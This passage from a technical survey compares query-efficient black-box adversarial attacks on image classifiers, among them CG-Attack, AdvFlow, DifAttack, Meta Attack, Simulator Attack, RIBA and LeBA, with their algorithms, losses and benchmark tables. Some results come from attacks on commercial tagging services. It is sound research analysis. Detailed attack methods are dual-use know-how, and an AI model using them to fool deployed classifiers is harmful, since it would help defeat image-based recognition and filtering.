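| Same as target's | TREMBA | 1,020 | 344 | 353 | 291 |
| Same as target's | CG-Attack | 82 | 43 | 66 | 30 |
| Different | SignHunter | 138 | 238 | 166 | 272 |
| Different | TREMBA | 1,043 | 843 | 764 | 945 |
| Different | CG-Attack | 222 | 310 | 295 | 189 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that different training images and classes do not significantly weaken CG-Attack. Its success rate stayed above 98%, but it lost its advantage over SignHunter on three of the four targets. It remained well ahead of TREMBA in both tests. Partial transfer keeps the attack from failing completely when the surrogate is a poor match, though it may then do no better than an attack without a surrogate.

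On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.05, CG-Attack succeeded on 97.3% to 100% of images and averaged 77 to 210 queries per success. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, it beat TREMBA and SignHunter on GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and SqueezeNet but lost to both on ResNet-18. Feng and colleagues report means of 196 to 332 queries for TREMBA, whereas Huang and Zhang had reported 8 to 27 with the same budget. The two papers use different targets and images and slightly different sets of surrogates, but a tenfold gap still leaves the ranking of CG-Attack and TREMBA on ImageNet in doubt.

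Feng and colleagues also tested attacks on Imagga, a commercial tagging service with more than 3,000 categories. The attacker had to remove an image's top three labels within 500 queries, a stricter goal than in the Google test. CG-Attack succeeded on 17 of 20 images, compared with 14 for SimBA and 13 for TREMBA.

### Learning from clean images (AdvFlow)

A flow can also serve as a prior without any surrogate. *AdvFlow* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) trains one on unaltered images only. The attacker converts the image into the flow's noise space, runs NES around that point and converts the result back. Because the flow has learned how pixels vary together in real images, a small change in that space tends to produce a perturbation that follows the shapes in the picture.

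This makes the attack harder to detect. Dolatabadi and colleagues compared AdvFlow with NAttack, a similar attack that searches pixels directly, using detectors trained to recognise adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, one detector scored 98% against NAttack and 67% against AdvFlow, where 50% is chance. When the flow had random weights, the score rose to 99.5%, so the resemblance to real images depends on training. The advantage was smaller on a dataset of house numbers, where one of the three detectors detected AdvFlow slightly more often than NAttack.

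In exchange, AdvFlow needed more queries on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, averaging 949 compared with 238 for NAttack on images for which every tested attack succeeded. Like AutoZOOM, it has a prior about images but none about classifiers. On three adversarially trained networks, AdvFlow needed fewer queries than NAttack, averaging about 430 compared with about 930, perhaps because changing these networks' predictions takes perturbations with more structure.

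### Separating appearance from adversarial effect (DifAttack)

*DifAttack* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) trains an autoencoder to reconstruct images, as AutoZOOM does, but also uses surrogate models in the training. The autoencoder splits its internal representation of an image into a visual feature, meant to determine how the image looks, and an adversarial feature, meant to determine whether the image fools a classifier.

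Training takes a clean image and an adversarial version made with PGD on a surrogate, and swaps their adversarial features. The clean image's visual feature combined with the adversarial image's adversarial feature should give an image that looks clean and fools all the surrogates. The opposite combination should look like the adversarial image but fool none of them. During the attack, the visual feature stays fixed while NES searches for a better adversarial feature. Unlike in TREMBA, the search vector is as large as the image, but it affects the result only through the adversarial feature.

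On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 12/255 and a limit of 10,000 queries, targeted DifAttack succeeded on 97% to 100% of images and averaged 1,901 to 3,201 queries, counting failures as 10,000. For CG-Attack, Liu and colleagues reported 91% to 93% and 3,972 to 4,801 queries, which they took from the CG-Attack paper. They did not test TREMBA. At a similar budget of 0.05, Huang and Zhang's targeted TREMBA attacks averaged 224 to 443 queries, but on other classifiers and with a generator trained for the chosen class. DifAttack uses one autoencoder, trained on untargeted examples, for all target classes.

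The autoencoder also transferred to another dataset. Liu and colleagues trained it and its surrogates on CIFAR-10, then attacked classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, leaving out ten classes that overlap with CIFAR-10. Untargeted DifAttack averaged 39 to 386 queries, compared with 59 to 691 for CG-Attack and 327 to 605 for SimBA. The researchers attribute the transfer to the reconstruction task. They argue that features that can rebuild an image depend less on one dataset than features trained only to produce perturbations.

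Their ablation supports the idea that good reconstruction matters. Replacing the trained separation with a random split of the features raised the mean number of queries on ResNet-18 from 156 to 2,324 and made the reconstruction error more than five times as large. Reconstruction errors use up part of the perturbation budget, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from separating the features. *DifAttack++* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) later extended the method to a hierarchy of such features.

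### Newer targets and tighter limits

Most of these tests used classifiers from before 2020 and allowed thousands of queries. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* compares the attacks with a limit of 100 queries and includes newer architectures such as Swin, a transformer, and MambaVision, which combines a transformer with a state-space model (another way of processing an image as a sequence). MCG-Attack extends CG-Attack by training the flow across several surrogates so that it adapts faster to a new target. The last two columns give the time to train each prior and the time per attacked image.

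| Attack | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin | MambaVision | Training | Per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFlow | 18.6% | 5.8% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 11 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| DifAttack | 46.7% | 17.2% | 23.9% | 17.2% | 1.4 hours | 3.3 minutes |
| CG-Attack | 44.0% | 22.2% | 19.5% | 13.4% | 4.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| MCG-Attack | 82.6% | 49.4% | 23.8% | 20.9% | 19 hours | 18 minutes |

All four attacks did much worse on the newer classifiers. A poor match between surrogates and targets may be part of the reason, but AdvFlow uses no surrogate and its success rate fell even more steeply. The newer classifiers therefore seem harder to attack with small perturbations in general, at least within 100 queries. MCG-Attack, which took the longest to train at 19 hours, did best by a wide margin on ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt but no better than DifAttack on Swin.

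The same 2026 paper proposes an attack that trains no prior of its own. A language model suggests plausible edits to the photograph, such as different weather or a new background, and an image editor makes them. The attack then uses the target's scores to guide the next suggestions. It succeeded on 94.1% of images against ResNet-50 and 89.3% against Swin, and took 26 seconds per image. But it has no ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget and can repaint most of the picture, so these rates don't show that it is better at finding small perturbations. It also avoids training time by relying on a large image editor and a language model that other developers had already trained.

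## Attackers trained across many models (Meta Attack and Simulator Attack)

TREMBA and CG-Attack learn from a few surrogates and then adjust to a new target by searching. An attacker who has several classifiers can also use meta-learning to prepare for this adjustment. The attacker treats each classifier in turn as an unknown target and trains a network to adapt to it from a few examples, so that the network can later adapt quickly to the real target.

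In ordinary training, a network learns one task from many examples. In meta-learning, it trains on many related tasks with only a few examples of each. The aim is to find starting weights θ from which a few gradient steps are enough to learn a new task. A simple method is Reptile. The trainer starts from θ, takes a few gradient steps on task i and arrives at weights θᵢ. After doing this for n tasks, they move θ a fraction ε of the way towards the average result:

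θ ← θ + (ε/n) Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ)

In model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), the trainer also tests each θᵢ on further examples of the same task. If Lᵢ is the loss on those examples, the update is

θ ← θ − (λ/n) Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ(θᵢ)

where λ is a learning rate and the gradient is with respect to the starting weights θ. Computing it means working back through every adaptation step, so MAML takes more time and memory than Reptile.

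### Predicting gradients with Meta Attack

*Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) treats each classifier as a separate task. The attack trains a small network, A, to predict the gradient of a classifier's loss at a given image, with one value for each number in the image.

To make the training data, they ran 10,000 images through each known classifier and computed the gradient gᵢ(x) of the loss

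ℓᵢ(x) = max( log p_y(x) − max_{j≠y} log pⱼ(x), 0 )

where p_y is the classifier's probability for the correct class. The network then learned to minimise ‖A(x) − gᵢ(x)‖², with Reptile combining the classifiers. For attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the training classifiers were VGG-13, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For Tiny ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with 64-by-64 images, they were VGG-13, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and the targets were VGG-19 and ResNet-34.

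The published pseudocode takes only one gradient step per task, although the text allows more. With one step, Reptile's update is the same as ordinary training on the average loss over all the classifiers.

During an attack, the attacker repeats a cycle of m steps:

1. For m − 1 steps, they use A's prediction as the gradient and change only the q numbers in the image where it is largest. These steps need no queries except to check whether the attack has succeeded.
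2. On the last step, they measure the target's gradient at q numbers, chosen by the size of the previous gradient values. This takes two queries per number, as in ZOO.
3. They change the image along the measured values and fine-tune A until its predictions at those numbers are closer to the measurements.

With q = 500, one round of measurements takes 1,000 queries, compared with 24,576 for a full gradient on Tiny ImageNet. The cycle was five steps long on CIFAR-10 and three on Tiny ImageNet. The table gives success rates and mean query counts on 1,000 images.

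| Target and goal | ZOO | AutoZOOM | Bandit | Meta Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, untargeted | 100%, 8,192 | 100%, 3,112 | 91%, 4,491 | 94%, 1,583 |
| Tiny ImageNet ResNet-34, untargeted | 100%, 25,344 | 100%, 9,770 | 73%, 9,978 | 99%, 3,268 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, targeted | 100%, 66,400 | 100%, 9,082 | not tested | 93%, 3,667 |
| Tiny ImageNet ResNet-34, targeted | 60%, 88,966 | 95%, 52,174 | not tested | 54%, 12,897 |

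*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, highlights how much Meta Attack reduces the number of queries in targeted attacks. But on Tiny ImageNet, targeted Meta Attack failed on 46% of images, compared with 5% for AutoZOOM, so its low query count probably leaves out many of the difficult images. On CIFAR-10, its targeted perturbations were also about 50% larger than AutoZOOM's.

The predictions were quite accurate. In untargeted attacks on the ResNet-34, their cosine similarity with the true gradient averaged 0.36, compared with 0.40 for ZOO's estimates. By the RGF formula, an estimate that accurate would need about 1,800 random directions.

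Meta-training accounts for only part of this. An attacker network that started with random weights and was fine-tuned in the same way during the attack also succeeded on many images. Meta-training reduced queries by about 30% on average. A network trained on CIFAR-10 classifiers needed only 8% to 11% more queries on Tiny ImageNet than one trained on Tiny ImageNet classifiers.

Training on a single classifier was much less useful. On MNIST, the attack averaged 1,899 queries with a network trained this way, 1,103 with a meta-trained network, and 1,721 with random weights, although with random weights it failed on 8.8% of images. Du and colleagues did not compare Reptile with ordinary training on the same set of classifiers, so the benefit may come from using several classifiers rather than from meta-learning.

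### Later tests of Meta Attack

Meta Attack did much worse in later comparisons. In *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, Ma, Chen and Yong (2020) retrained it on 14 classifiers and attacked four CIFAR-10 targets with an ℓ2 budget of 4.6. Meta Attack averaged 1,611 to 2,359 queries, while the bandit attack averaged 66 to 151 and succeeded on every image.

The perturbation budget probably explains much of the reversal. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Du and colleagues, the untargeted perturbations had an average ℓ2 size of 0.34. Ma and colleagues allowed a budget 13 times as large, which lets an attacker succeed with a rough direction and makes accurate measurements a poor use of queries. They also set q to 125, so each round of measurements took 250 queries, more than twice the bandit attack's median for an entire attack.

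Attacks without a surrogate have also improved. One of them, Square Attack, is a random search that changes square patches of the image. *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Square Attack averaged 166 to 342 queries on CIFAR-10, compared with 602 to 759 for Meta Attack on the same targets.

### Imitating the target with Simulator Attack

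Ma and colleagues attribute Meta Attack's poor results partly to its training data, which contain natural images but none of the altered images that arise during an attack. They also argue that its network is too small to predict a full gradient map. Their own method, Simulator Attack, trains a network to imitate the target's class scores, so the attacker can send many of the queries to the imitation instead of the target.

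The training data are recordings of attacks. For each task, Ma and colleagues ran the bandit attack on a known classifier and saved 100 pairs of queries along with the classifier's scores. The simulator, a ResNet-34, takes 12 gradient steps on the first 50 pairs and then has to predict the scores for the other 50. This matches its job in a real attack, where it learns from early queries and answers later ones. The loss in both halves is

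L = (1/n) Σᵢ ( ‖M(aᵢ) − N(aᵢ)‖² + ‖M(bᵢ) − N(bᵢ)‖² )

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two queries in pair i, M gives the simulator's scores and N gives the known classifier's. Ma and colleagues updated the starting weights with MAML, in batches of 30 tasks, and used 30,000 tasks in all.

The attack on a new target follows the bandit attack, with one pair of queries per iteration:

1. For the first 10 iterations, send both queries to the target and store its answers.
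2. After that, send every fifth pair to the target and the other four to the simulator.
3. At each real query pair after the first 10 iterations, add the answers to the store, drop the oldest and fine-tune the simulator on the 10 most recent pairs.
4. In every iteration, real or simulated, update the running gradient estimate and move the image.

A hundred iterations therefore take 56 queries instead of 200. The table gives success rates and the mean number of queries over successful attacks, for 1,000 images per dataset and a limit of 10,000 queries. Perturbations were limited to 4.6 under ℓ2 and 8/255 under ℓ∞. P-RGF used a single ResNet as its surrogate.

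| Target and norm, untargeted | Meta Attack | P-RGF | Bandit | Simulator Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 WRN-28, ℓ2 | 98.6%, 1,853 | 100%, 76 | 100%, 107 | 100%, 48 |
| CIFAR-10 PyramidNet-272, ℓ∞ | 90.6%, 3,456 | 97.3%, 742 | 99.6%, 1,015 | 96.5%, 779 |
| CIFAR-100 PyramidNet-272, ℓ∞ | 99.7%, 1,102 | 99.3%, 308 | 100%, 266 | 100%, 129 |
| Tiny ImageNet DenseNet-121, ℓ∞ | 71.1%, 3,789 | 94.5%, 883 | 99.2%, 964 | 99.4%, 811 |
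| Tiny ImageNet ResNeXt-101, ℓ∞ | 33.8%, 4,101 | 83.9%, 1,583 | 94.1%, 1,737 | 96.8%, 1,380 |

On ordinary targets, Simulator Attack reduced the mean number of queries by at most a factor of 2.2 compared with the bandit attack, although the paper's abstract describes a reduction of several orders of magnitude. Some of the smaller reductions disappear if each failed attack is counted as 10,000 queries. On the CIFAR-10 PyramidNet, for example, the bandit attack then averages about 1,050 queries and Simulator Attack about 1,100.

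The simulator helped more with targeted attacks on Tiny ImageNet. In ℓ2 attacks on the ResNeXt-101, it raised the success rate from 72.2% to 84.9% and lowered the mean number of queries from 3,550 to 2,558. Difficult attacks may require more frequent queries to the target. In targeted ℓ2 attacks on a CIFAR-100 WRN-40, sending every third pair to the target gave a success rate of 92.6%, compared with 83.9% for every fifth pair.

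### What the simulator's training adds

Ma and colleagues also ran the attack with an untrained simulator and with one trained on the same recordings without meta-learning. They attacked the CIFAR-10 PyramidNet under the ℓ2 norm, and every attack succeeded.

| Attack | Mean queries | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 151 | 110 |
| Untrained simulator | 105 | 52 |
| Simulator with ordinary training | 102 | 52 |
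| Simulator with meta-learning | 92 | 52 |

The untrained simulator accounts for 46 of the 59 queries saved. It learns something during the attack because it is fine-tuned on the target's outputs, but the schedule of steps and queries probably matters more. The image moves in every iteration, so the attack takes five steps for each pair of real queries. A median of 52 queries corresponds to about 90 iterations, compared with 55 iterations for the bandit attack. Even if the simulator's outputs are mostly noise, the running estimate still contains what the attacker learned from the target, and the extra steps use that information. Measuring the simulator's own contribution would require a comparison with a bandit attack that takes five steps per pair of queries and has no simulator.

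Meta-learning helped most on the hardest images, reducing the maximum number of queries from 1,470 with the untrained simulator to 834. The comparison covers only one target model and an easy kind of attack, so an accurate simulator could be more valuable in targeted attacks.

### Resemblance to the target and the cost of training

The simulator did not reduce queries most on the targets that resembled its training models, as it should have if it depended on having seen similar architectures. Ten of the 14 CIFAR training models were residual networks, as were all the targets except GDAS. Under the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, with failures counted as 10,000 queries, the simulator reduced the mean query count by about 34% on GDAS but by no more than 3% on the others. The Tiny ImageNet training models included three DenseNets, yet the reduction was smaller on DenseNet-121 than on either ResNeXt target.

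How the target was trained makes a clearer difference. Against adversarially trained ResNet-50s, Simulator Attack succeeded less often than the bandit attack on all three datasets (35.6% compared with 44.9% on CIFAR-100). It used fewer queries when it succeeded, but the reduction did not make up for the additional failures. Ma and colleagues had removed ResNets from the training models for this test, so the targets also differed from those models in architecture.

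The simulator also has one output for each of the target's classes, so an attacker would have to change and retrain the simulator to attack a classifier with a different list of classes.

Training a simulator took 72 hours on one V100 graphics processor, not counting the time to train or obtain the 14 to 16 classifiers the attacker needs first. In the PyramidNet test, the trained simulator used 13 fewer queries per image than the untrained one, which saves about three cents per image at Clarifai's rate. An attacker would need to attack a great many images, or much harder ones, to recover the cost of training.

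None of this training requires queries to the target. In *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks*, Moraffah and Liu (2024) instead use up to a million queries to train a generator for one target, then attack new images without querying the target again. With access to scores, their untargeted attack succeeded on 90% to 92% of CIFAR-10 images. A million queries spread over 1,000 images is 1,000 queries per image, far more than Simulator Attack needs on CIFAR-10, but the average keeps falling as the attacker adds images.

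### Treating each image as a task

Yin and colleagues treated each image, rather than each classifier, as a task. Their meta conditional generator (MCG) produces perturbations for a given image with a conditional flow like CG-Attack's. In their tests, they trained it on a single surrogate per dataset, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They first fitted the flow to perturbations made with PGD, then used Reptile to train it to fool the surrogate, taking four gradient steps on each of 16 images per batch.

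When attacking a new image, they fine-tune the surrogate's last three layers on the target's outputs for earlier queries, then fine-tune the generator on the new image using the updated surrogate. Another attack then starts from a perturbation produced by the generator. The table shows how this changes Square Attack's mean query count in untargeted attacks. Each range covers four targets, and both versions succeeded on nearly every image.

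| Surrogate's classes | Target's classes | Square Attack | With MCG | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 166–342 | 30–58 | 82–83% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 73–211 | 25–124 | 41–70% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 104–214 | 48–93 | 38–57% |
| Five from ImageNet | Five others from ImageNet | 207–633 | 176–572 | 10–24% |

The savings shrink as the surrogate's training data become less like the target's. The ordinary ImageNet test also favoured MCG, because the generator trained on images from the same ten classes that the researchers attacked.

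As in Simulator Attack, adapting to the target contributed little. On an ImageNet ResNet-18, a flow fitted only to PGD perturbations fooled the target on the first query for 35.2% of images. Training it with Reptile before the attack raised this to 56.8%, fine-tuning it on each image to 57.9%, and updating the surrogate to 60.1%. The basic flow's training did not use the surrogate's loss, so the comparison doesn't show whether Reptile was better than ordinary training with that loss.

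MCG also helped against Imagga's tagging service, with the same goal and query limit as in the CG-Attack test. On 100 images, it raised Square Attack's success rate from 49% to 69% and SignHunter's from 51% to 82%.

*Boosting Black-Box Adversarial Attacks with Meta Learning* (2022) describes a simpler method that uses no generator and instead learns one starting perturbation for each target class. The attacker adds this perturbation to the image and, if that doesn't fool the classifier, continues with RGF.

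### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, to earn as much reward as possible. In an attack, the action is a change to the image, and the reward rises as the target gets closer to a mistake. Some attacks, such as RLAB (2023) and QTRL (2025), train the agent in advance and then apply it to new images. RIBA, introduced in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026), instead trains a new agent for every image, so it needs no surrogate or advance training.

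RIBA has two parts. The actor is a Gaussian distribution over perturbations, with an adjustable mean and spread for each number. The critic is a tiny network with six hidden units that predicts the reward for a perturbation:

R(δ) = max_{k≠y} log p_k(x + δ) − log p_y(x + δ)

After each query, the attacker updates the critic 40 times on the rewards observed so far, then updates the actor 120 times to find perturbations that the critic rates highly. Neither update queries the target. The critic is in effect a small surrogate that learns from scratch how the target responds to changes in one image.

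Krone and colleagues compared RIBA with Square Attack under a limit of 10,000 queries. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet.

| Target | Square Attack: success, mean, median | RIBA: success, mean, median |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | 100%, 147, 67 | 100%, 107, 50 |
| ImageNet Inception-v3 | 99.6%, 221, 31 | 99.2%, 239, 66 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 99.9%, 204, 102 | 100%, 311, 79 |

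RIBA's clearest advantage is on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the model on which the researchers tuned its settings. For ViT-B/16, the abstract reports the 22.5% reduction in the median but omits the mean, which was 52% higher than Square Attack's. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, RIBA succeeded on 18 of 100 images, as many as PGD did with access to the network's gradient.

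## Retraining the surrogate on the target's answers (LeBA)

Simulator Attack adjusts a pretrained imitation of the target during the attack. An attacker can also train a surrogate entirely on the target's answers. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) did this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, with a target that returns only its top label. They called the surrogate a substitute model.

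The attacker starts with a small set of images, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit, and queries the target for their labels. They train a surrogate on the labelled images, then make a new image from each image x in the set:

x_new = x + λ·sign(∇F_y(x))

Here F_y is the surrogate's score for y, the label the target gave to x, and λ is a small step. The surrogate's score changes quickly in this direction, so the surrogate needs more labelled images there to match the target. The attacker queries the target for the new labels, retrains the surrogate and repeats. Papernot and colleagues also tried Gaussian noise as training images, but the surrogates did not learn from it.

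The set doubles in each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. Papernot and colleagues tested the method on digit classifiers they had trained through Amazon's and Google's online services. With 800 queries, a logistic regression surrogate produced adversarial examples that fooled Amazon's classifier on 96.2% of 10,000 images and Google's on 88.9%. With 6,400 queries, a neural network surrogate raised the rates to 96.8% and 97.2%. They reduced the number of queries to 2,000, with success rates still above 91%, by extending only a random sample of the images in later rounds and periodically reversing the step.

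6,400 queries would be a lot for a single image, but spread over 10,000 images they come to 0.64 each. However, these images were small and greyscale, and the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3, six times the usual ImageNet limit of 0.05. A classifier of 43 types of traffic sign was harder to fool. Doubling an initial set of 1,000 images six times takes 64,000 queries, more than the 35,000 images in the target's training set. With the same 0.3 limit, the adversarial examples fooled the target 64% to 69% of the time.

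### Guiding SimBA with a fixed surrogate

Yang and colleagues avoid the separate training stage by starting with a surrogate pretrained on ImageNet and updating it with answers the attack already collects. Their method, Learnable Black-Box Attack (LeBA), builds on SimBA, which changes an image along one direction at a time and keeps the changes that help. They first improved SimBA with a surrogate whose weights stay fixed.

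The first improvement, SimBA+, changes how the attack picks which colour values to alter. SimBA's pixel version picks them uniformly at random, whereas SimBA+ picks them with probability proportional to |M|, where M is the surrogate's gradient. It therefore tries the values that most affect the surrogate's output more often. A Gaussian filter then spreads each change over neighbouring pixels.

The second, SimBA++, adds a transfer attack called TIMI. TIMI moves the image along a running sum of the surrogate's gradients, after smoothing each gradient with a Gaussian filter. The smoothing approximates an average over slightly shifted copies of the image, which helps the result transfer. SimBA++ repeats the following cycle until the target misclassifies the image:

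1. Run ten steps of TIMI on the surrogate, starting from the current image, and save the surrogate's gradient M. Query the target with the result and keep it if it brings the target closer to a mistake.
2. For the next 19 iterations, run SimBA's add-or-subtract search on the target, with small smoothed changes at positions chosen using M.

The published pseudocode reverses the schedule, running TIMI in 19 of every 20 iterations. The formula for keeping the image within the ℓ2 budget also inverts a ratio, so it would enlarge a perturbation that was already too large.

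TIMI alone fooled Inception-v3 on 49.0% of the images, which allows many attacks to finish early. For the rest, it gives the search a better starting point. Yang and colleagues also argue that returning to TIMI every 20 iterations helps the search escape when small changes to the image no longer make progress.

### Training the surrogate's gradient

Every query in step 2 measures how the target responds to a small, known change Δ. Let P and P′ be the target's probability for the correct class before and after the change, and let g be the gradient of log P. Then

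g·Δ ≈ log P′ − log P

The surrogate gives its own prediction of this number. If S(x) is its probability for the correct class and g_S is the gradient of log S(x), the prediction is g_S·Δ. LeBA updates the surrogate's weights to bring its predictions closer to the measurements. For n stored measurements, the backward loss is

L_B = (1/n) Σᵢ [ g_S(xᵢ)·Δᵢ − γ(log Pᵢ′ − log Pᵢ) ]²

The scale factor γ is there because one model's gradient may be consistently longer than the other's, which makes no difference to the attack. LeBA starts with γ = 3 and adjusts it after each batch of measurements:

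γ ← 0.9γ + 0.1·Σ|g_S·Δ| / Σ|log P′ − log P|

There is also a forward loss, which compares the probabilities themselves:

L_F = (1/n) Σᵢ [ S(xᵢ) − Pᵢ ]²

LeBA collects 24 measurements, updates the surrogate to reduce L_B + 0.01·L_F, discards the measurements and starts collecting again.

Minimising the backward loss requires second-order differentiation. In ordinary training, the loss depends on the network's output, and one round of backpropagation gives its derivative with respect to the weights θ. The backward loss depends on g_S, which is already a derivative with respect to the image. To reduce the loss, the attacker therefore needs

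∇_θ( ∇ₓ log S(x) · Δ )

This is a second derivative, taken first with respect to the image and then with respect to the weights. The attacker doesn't need the full matrix of these second derivatives, which would have a row for each weight and a column for each of the image's 268,203 numbers, because g_S·Δ is a single number. Software such as PyTorch can record the computation of g_S and then backpropagate through it to get the derivative of g_S·Δ with respect to all the weights at once.

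Twenty-four slopes contain very little information about a gradient with 268,203 entries. The update helps only if fitting the surrogate to those slopes also improves its gradient in other directions.

### How much of the saving comes from learning

Yang and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on the 1,000 ImageNet images that Cheng and colleagues had used for P-RGF. They used a ResNet-152 surrogate, an ℓ2 budget of 16.4 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives the results against Inception-v3. The last row uses the surrogate as trained by the end of the LeBA run, with its weights frozen.

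| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries over successes | Mean with failures as 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA with smoothing | 97.8% | 874.5 | 1,075 |
| SimBA+ | 98.2% | 725.2 | 892 |
| SimBA++ | 99.2% | 295.7 | 373 |
| LeBA | 99.4% | 243.8 | 302 |
| Learned weights reused | 99.4% | 230.6 | 289 |

With failures included, LeBA uses 773 fewer queries per image than SimBA. The fixed surrogate accounts for 702 of these (91%). Choosing positions by the surrogate's gradient saves 183 queries, and adding TIMI saves another 519. Retraining the surrogate saves the remaining 71, a 19% reduction compared with SimBA++. Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, averaged 352 queries over its successes, so SimBA was not the strongest surrogate-free starting point.

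The last row of the table shows results from reusing the learned weights on the same images they were learned from. For a fairer test, Yang and colleagues used the weights to attack the same targets on 1,000 new images. In the next table, each failed attack counts as 10,000 queries.

| Target | SimBA | SimBA++ | LeBA | New images, original weights | New images, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
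| Inception-v3 | 1,075 | 373 | 302 | 213 | 171 |
| ResNet-50 | 910 | 197 | 189 | 110 | 97 |
| VGG-16 | 423 | 176 | 155 | 99 | 96 |
| Inception-v4 | 1,486 | 583 | 473 | 362 | 324 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 2,195 | 952 | 837 | 558 | 524 |

On the new images, the learned weights reduced the mean number of queries by between 2% and 20%, so some of what the surrogate had learned about the target carried over from the first set. For Inception-v3, this training took about 300 queries on each of 1,000 images, or about 300,000 in all. LeBA updates the surrogate only about ten times during a typical attack, so an attacker with one image may gain much less. A test that reset the surrogate before every image would measure that attacker's gain.

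On the original images, learning helped least against ResNet-50, which belongs to the same family as the surrogate. Yang and colleagues ran each attack three times, and the worst LeBA run against ResNet-50 took more queries than the best SimBA++ run. Against Inception-v3, every LeBA run was clearly better. Learning also reduced the queries used in successful attacks on three defended versions of Inception-v3 by about 16%.

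### What the ablations show

The backward loss is more useful than the forward loss. Against Inception-v3, successful attacks took a mean of 257.8 queries when the surrogate was trained with the backward loss alone, 276.8 with the forward loss alone, and 243.8 with both. Training the surrogate's gradient directly evidently corrects it more than matching the target's probabilities at a few images does.

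Yang and colleagues also tried keeping the surrogate fixed and training a second network to correct its gradient. This averaged 286.5 queries, only slightly fewer than the 295.7 without learning. The second network had to learn from scratch, whereas LeBA changes a network that already classifies images well.

The scale factor γ made little difference to the number of queries in successful attacks, which averaged 250.4 with γ fixed at 1 and 248.3 with γ fixed at 3. With failures included, the adaptive version has a larger advantage over γ = 1, averaging 302 queries compared with 338, but most of that gap comes from about three more failures with γ = 1 among the 1,000 images.

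The choice of surrogate matters more. LeBA reduced the mean number of queries with each of three ResNet surrogates, and the smallest, ResNet-50, did about as well as ResNet-152. With VGG-16, the mean over successful attacks did not improve (336.6 queries without learning and 337.8 with it), although the success rate rose from 98.7% to 99.1%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the learning method is not sensitive to the choice of surrogate, but the VGG-16 result is a partial exception.

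A longer transfer attack also reduces the number of queries. Running TIMI for 15 steps instead of 10 lowered LeBA's mean query count, including failures, from 302 to 262. This reduction is more than half as large as the one from learning, and the extra steps require only computation on the surrogate.

### Tuning on labels and attacking easy images first

Training a surrogate on an attack's queries can also make it worse. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) first make an adversarial example on several surrogates and try it on the target. If the example fails, they start NES or AutoZOOM from it. They then add images from the search, with the target's labels, to the surrogates' training set and fine-tune the surrogates before attacking more images.

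In targeted attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the starting points reduced the number of queries AutoZOOM needed per adversarial example from 1,203 to 276. Part of this reduction came from the 63.6% of examples that worked immediately, but the remaining images also needed fewer queries, 781 instead of 2,143. On ImageNet, only 3.4% of the examples transferred directly, but using them all as starting points still reduced the number of queries NES needed from 18,797 to 14,430.

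Fine-tuning had mixed results. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogates that fool the target without any search.

| Target, targeted attack | Search | Queries per adversarial example: fixed, tuned | Transfer rate: fixed, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AutoZOOM | 282, 194 | 60.6%, 74.7% |
| MNIST | NES | 1,000, 671 | 60.6%, 76.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoZOOM | 276, 459 | 65.6%, 19.7% |
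| CIFAR-10 | NES | 340, 427 | 65.6%, 40.7% |

Suya and colleagues suspect that the images from a search are too similar to one another to train a CIFAR-10 classifier well. The fine-tuning set also began with only the 1,000 images under attack, far fewer than in the original training data. They did not test fine-tuning on ImageNet because it would have taken too much computation.

LeBA's success on ImageNet suggests that the kind of feedback matters. Two nearly identical images with the same label add little to a classifier's training set, but if the attacker knows how the score changed between them, the pair measures a slope, which the backward loss uses.

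Suya and colleagues found a larger reduction in queries for attackers who don't care which images they succeed on. The attacker uses the surrogates to make an adversarial example for every image. They rank the images by how many surrogates the example fools and how few PGD steps it took, then try each example on the target once, in that order. If they need more successes, they run the full search on the remaining images, starting with those whose first query came closest to fooling the target.

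On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, this strategy found ten adversarial examples among 1,000 images in about 20 queries. Attacking the images in random order, with a full AutoZOOM search after each failed transfer, took 24,054 queries. Most of the difference comes from trying the transfers on all the images before starting any search, since a search takes far more queries. Trying the transfers in random order would have taken about 101 queries, so the ranking saved about 80.

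The ranking matters more once the attacker has tried all the transfers. The attacker needed 1,248 queries to find ten further examples on the same network when ordering images by the target's scores, 3,465 when ordering them by PGD steps on the surrogates, and 26,336 in random order. On ImageNet, ten successes among 100 images took 78,844 queries with the two-stage strategy and 285,855 without it. None of this reduces the number of queries needed to attack one particular image.

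### Using answers to guide the search (PriSM)

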